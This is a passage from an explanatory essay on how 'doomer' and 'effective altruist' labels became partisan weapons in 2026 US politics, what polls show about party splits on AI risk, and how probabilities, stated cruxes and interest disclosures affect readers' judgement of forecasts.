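A better experiment would have people read an exaggerated, dismissive or accurate account of an AI system, then work with that system on questions it sometimes gets wrong. If hype creates misplaced trust, readers of the exaggerated account should accept more of the wrong answers, and if dismissal does harm, readers of the dismissive account should reject more of the right ones. Preparation for future change is harder to test, because researchers would have to follow people for years to see who retrained or saved money.

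### How the labels entered politics

Within two weeks of the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told reporters that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. This went further than the statement, which ranked AI alongside nuclear war as a priority but gave no probability and didn't say that the two were equally dangerous. Guterres also treated the signatories as if they spoke for experts in general.

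In the United States, the names of the camps have since become terms of attack. In September 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and others called for slower development. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), President Trump rejected the idea and told Jensen Huang that "the whole thing is a hoax". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A Defense Department account on X posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

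That post is well documented. Scribner reported it for Axios on 15 September, and *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes more of it, including the boast that the country would remain "AI DOMINANT". *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an opinion article in a student newspaper, gives a different wording, that the country "will NEVER be an effective altruist country", and dates it to 16 September. This wording may come from a second post, but neither Scribner nor Forlini mentions it.

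The label has some basis. Funders linked to effective altruism have paid for AI safety work for years, and Scribner notes that one of them reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. But officials apply it loosely. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced earlier in the year that he was designating Anthropic a security risk, he wrote of the company's "defective altruism". That dispute was about who decides how the military may use AI, not whether AI will kill everyone. Neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist. If 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, very few of them can have got the idea from a philosophical movement.

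Some critics accuse effective altruists of wanting to restrict the AI industry, while critics on the left accuse them of giving its owners excuses. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic*, that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped to launch the movement, objects in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026) that the administration's attack leaves out most of what the movement does. He points to the $1.4 billion that the charity evaluator GiveWell has directed to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives. Readers who know effective altruism only as an insult would not learn about its work on malaria nets or whether AI is dangerous.

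It is unclear whether the campaign changed anyone's mind. Forlini writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But Politico published that poll on 16 September, a day after Scribner's report, so the poll can hardly show what happened afterwards. Navigator's figures moved in AI's favour between September and October, though many other things happened in those weeks.

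### Do opinions about AI now follow party?

Labels like these could turn a view about AI into a sign of party membership, and people might then reason about AI in ways that protect their political identity. Polls so far show a gap between the parties, but its size is uncertain.

In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, which makes party a very poor guide to what someone thinks. The gap was much wider in a poll taken on 18–21 September, days after Trump's remarks. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious". The gap may have grown from 7 points to 24 because Republicans followed their president. But the two pollsters asked different questions, and a strong phrase like "very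 serious" may divide the parties more than mild concern does. Telling these explanations apart would require answers to the same question from the same people before and after Trump's remarks.

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises Politico's finding that Americans are split on whether to slow AI development if that means falling behind other countries, with Trump's voters more likely to prioritise the lead. Someone can take the danger of AI seriously and still think falling behind China would be worse, so this split isn't necessarily a disagreement about AI.

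The parties are closer on other questions. Ortutay and Sanders report that most people in both parties want the government to protect workers. When adults don't have to choose between the two concerns, about eight in ten think it highly important to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers, the more immediate concern. A September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, a position that neither "doomer" nor "accelerationist" describes.

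Voters don't yet clearly trust one party more than the other on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more on the issue. Navigator Research, however, gives Democrats a small advantage, and few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better.

Laws with broad support could become harder to pass once they are given a partisan label. Forlini reports that some people fear the attacks could undo the common ground that was beginning to form.

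### What might help readers and journalists

Forecasters could state a probability and a date to avoid the ambiguity seen in descriptions of the Politico poll. Forlini describes the 63% as people who see "at least a moderate risk" of AI destroying humanity, while Politico wrote of "a real possibility". One reader might take these phrases to mean 2% and another 40%.

Climate research offers good evidence that numbers help people understand how likely a forecast is meant to be. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which uses "very likely" to mean a probability above 90%. Readers tended to interpret such phrases as much closer to 50% than the scientists intended, but were more accurate when the numbers appeared beside the words. Admitting uncertainty also seems to do little harm to trust. In experiments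 published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly, while vague verbal warnings reduced it more.

Those studies involved climate findings and quantities such as unemployment, for which scientists have measurements. A probability of extinction from AI is a personal judgement, and a bare number can make it look like a measurement. Numbers also don't help if people mix them up, as newspapers did when they compared AI 2027's most likely year with a later median. Journalists would do better to report the median with a range and say whose forecast it is.

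A second practice is to record what would change a forecaster's mind. A reporter could ask a president who calls the danger a hoax what would persuade him otherwise, and ask someone who expects extinction what would reassure them. No experiment seems to have tested whether readers judge forecasts better when they see the answers. The answers can also be unreliable, as the 2023 debate on AI risk showed. Still, a rough answer on record, like Daniel Litt's bet, makes it harder for forecasters to change later what would count as proving them wrong.

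The evidence for disclosing interests is the least encouraging, though the case for it seems the most obvious. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it, so those people ended up worse off than they would have been without the disclosure.

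It can also be hard to tell whether a speaker's financial interest in AI makes a claim more or less credible. Mathur reports that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who could make billions when it sells shares to the public, says the industry's direction terrifies him. His stake is a reason to doubt him if warnings advertise a product's power, but a reason to believe him if they invite regulation that would lower the stake's value. Readers should know about the investment, but they would learn more if the journalist also asked someone with no money in the company about the claim.
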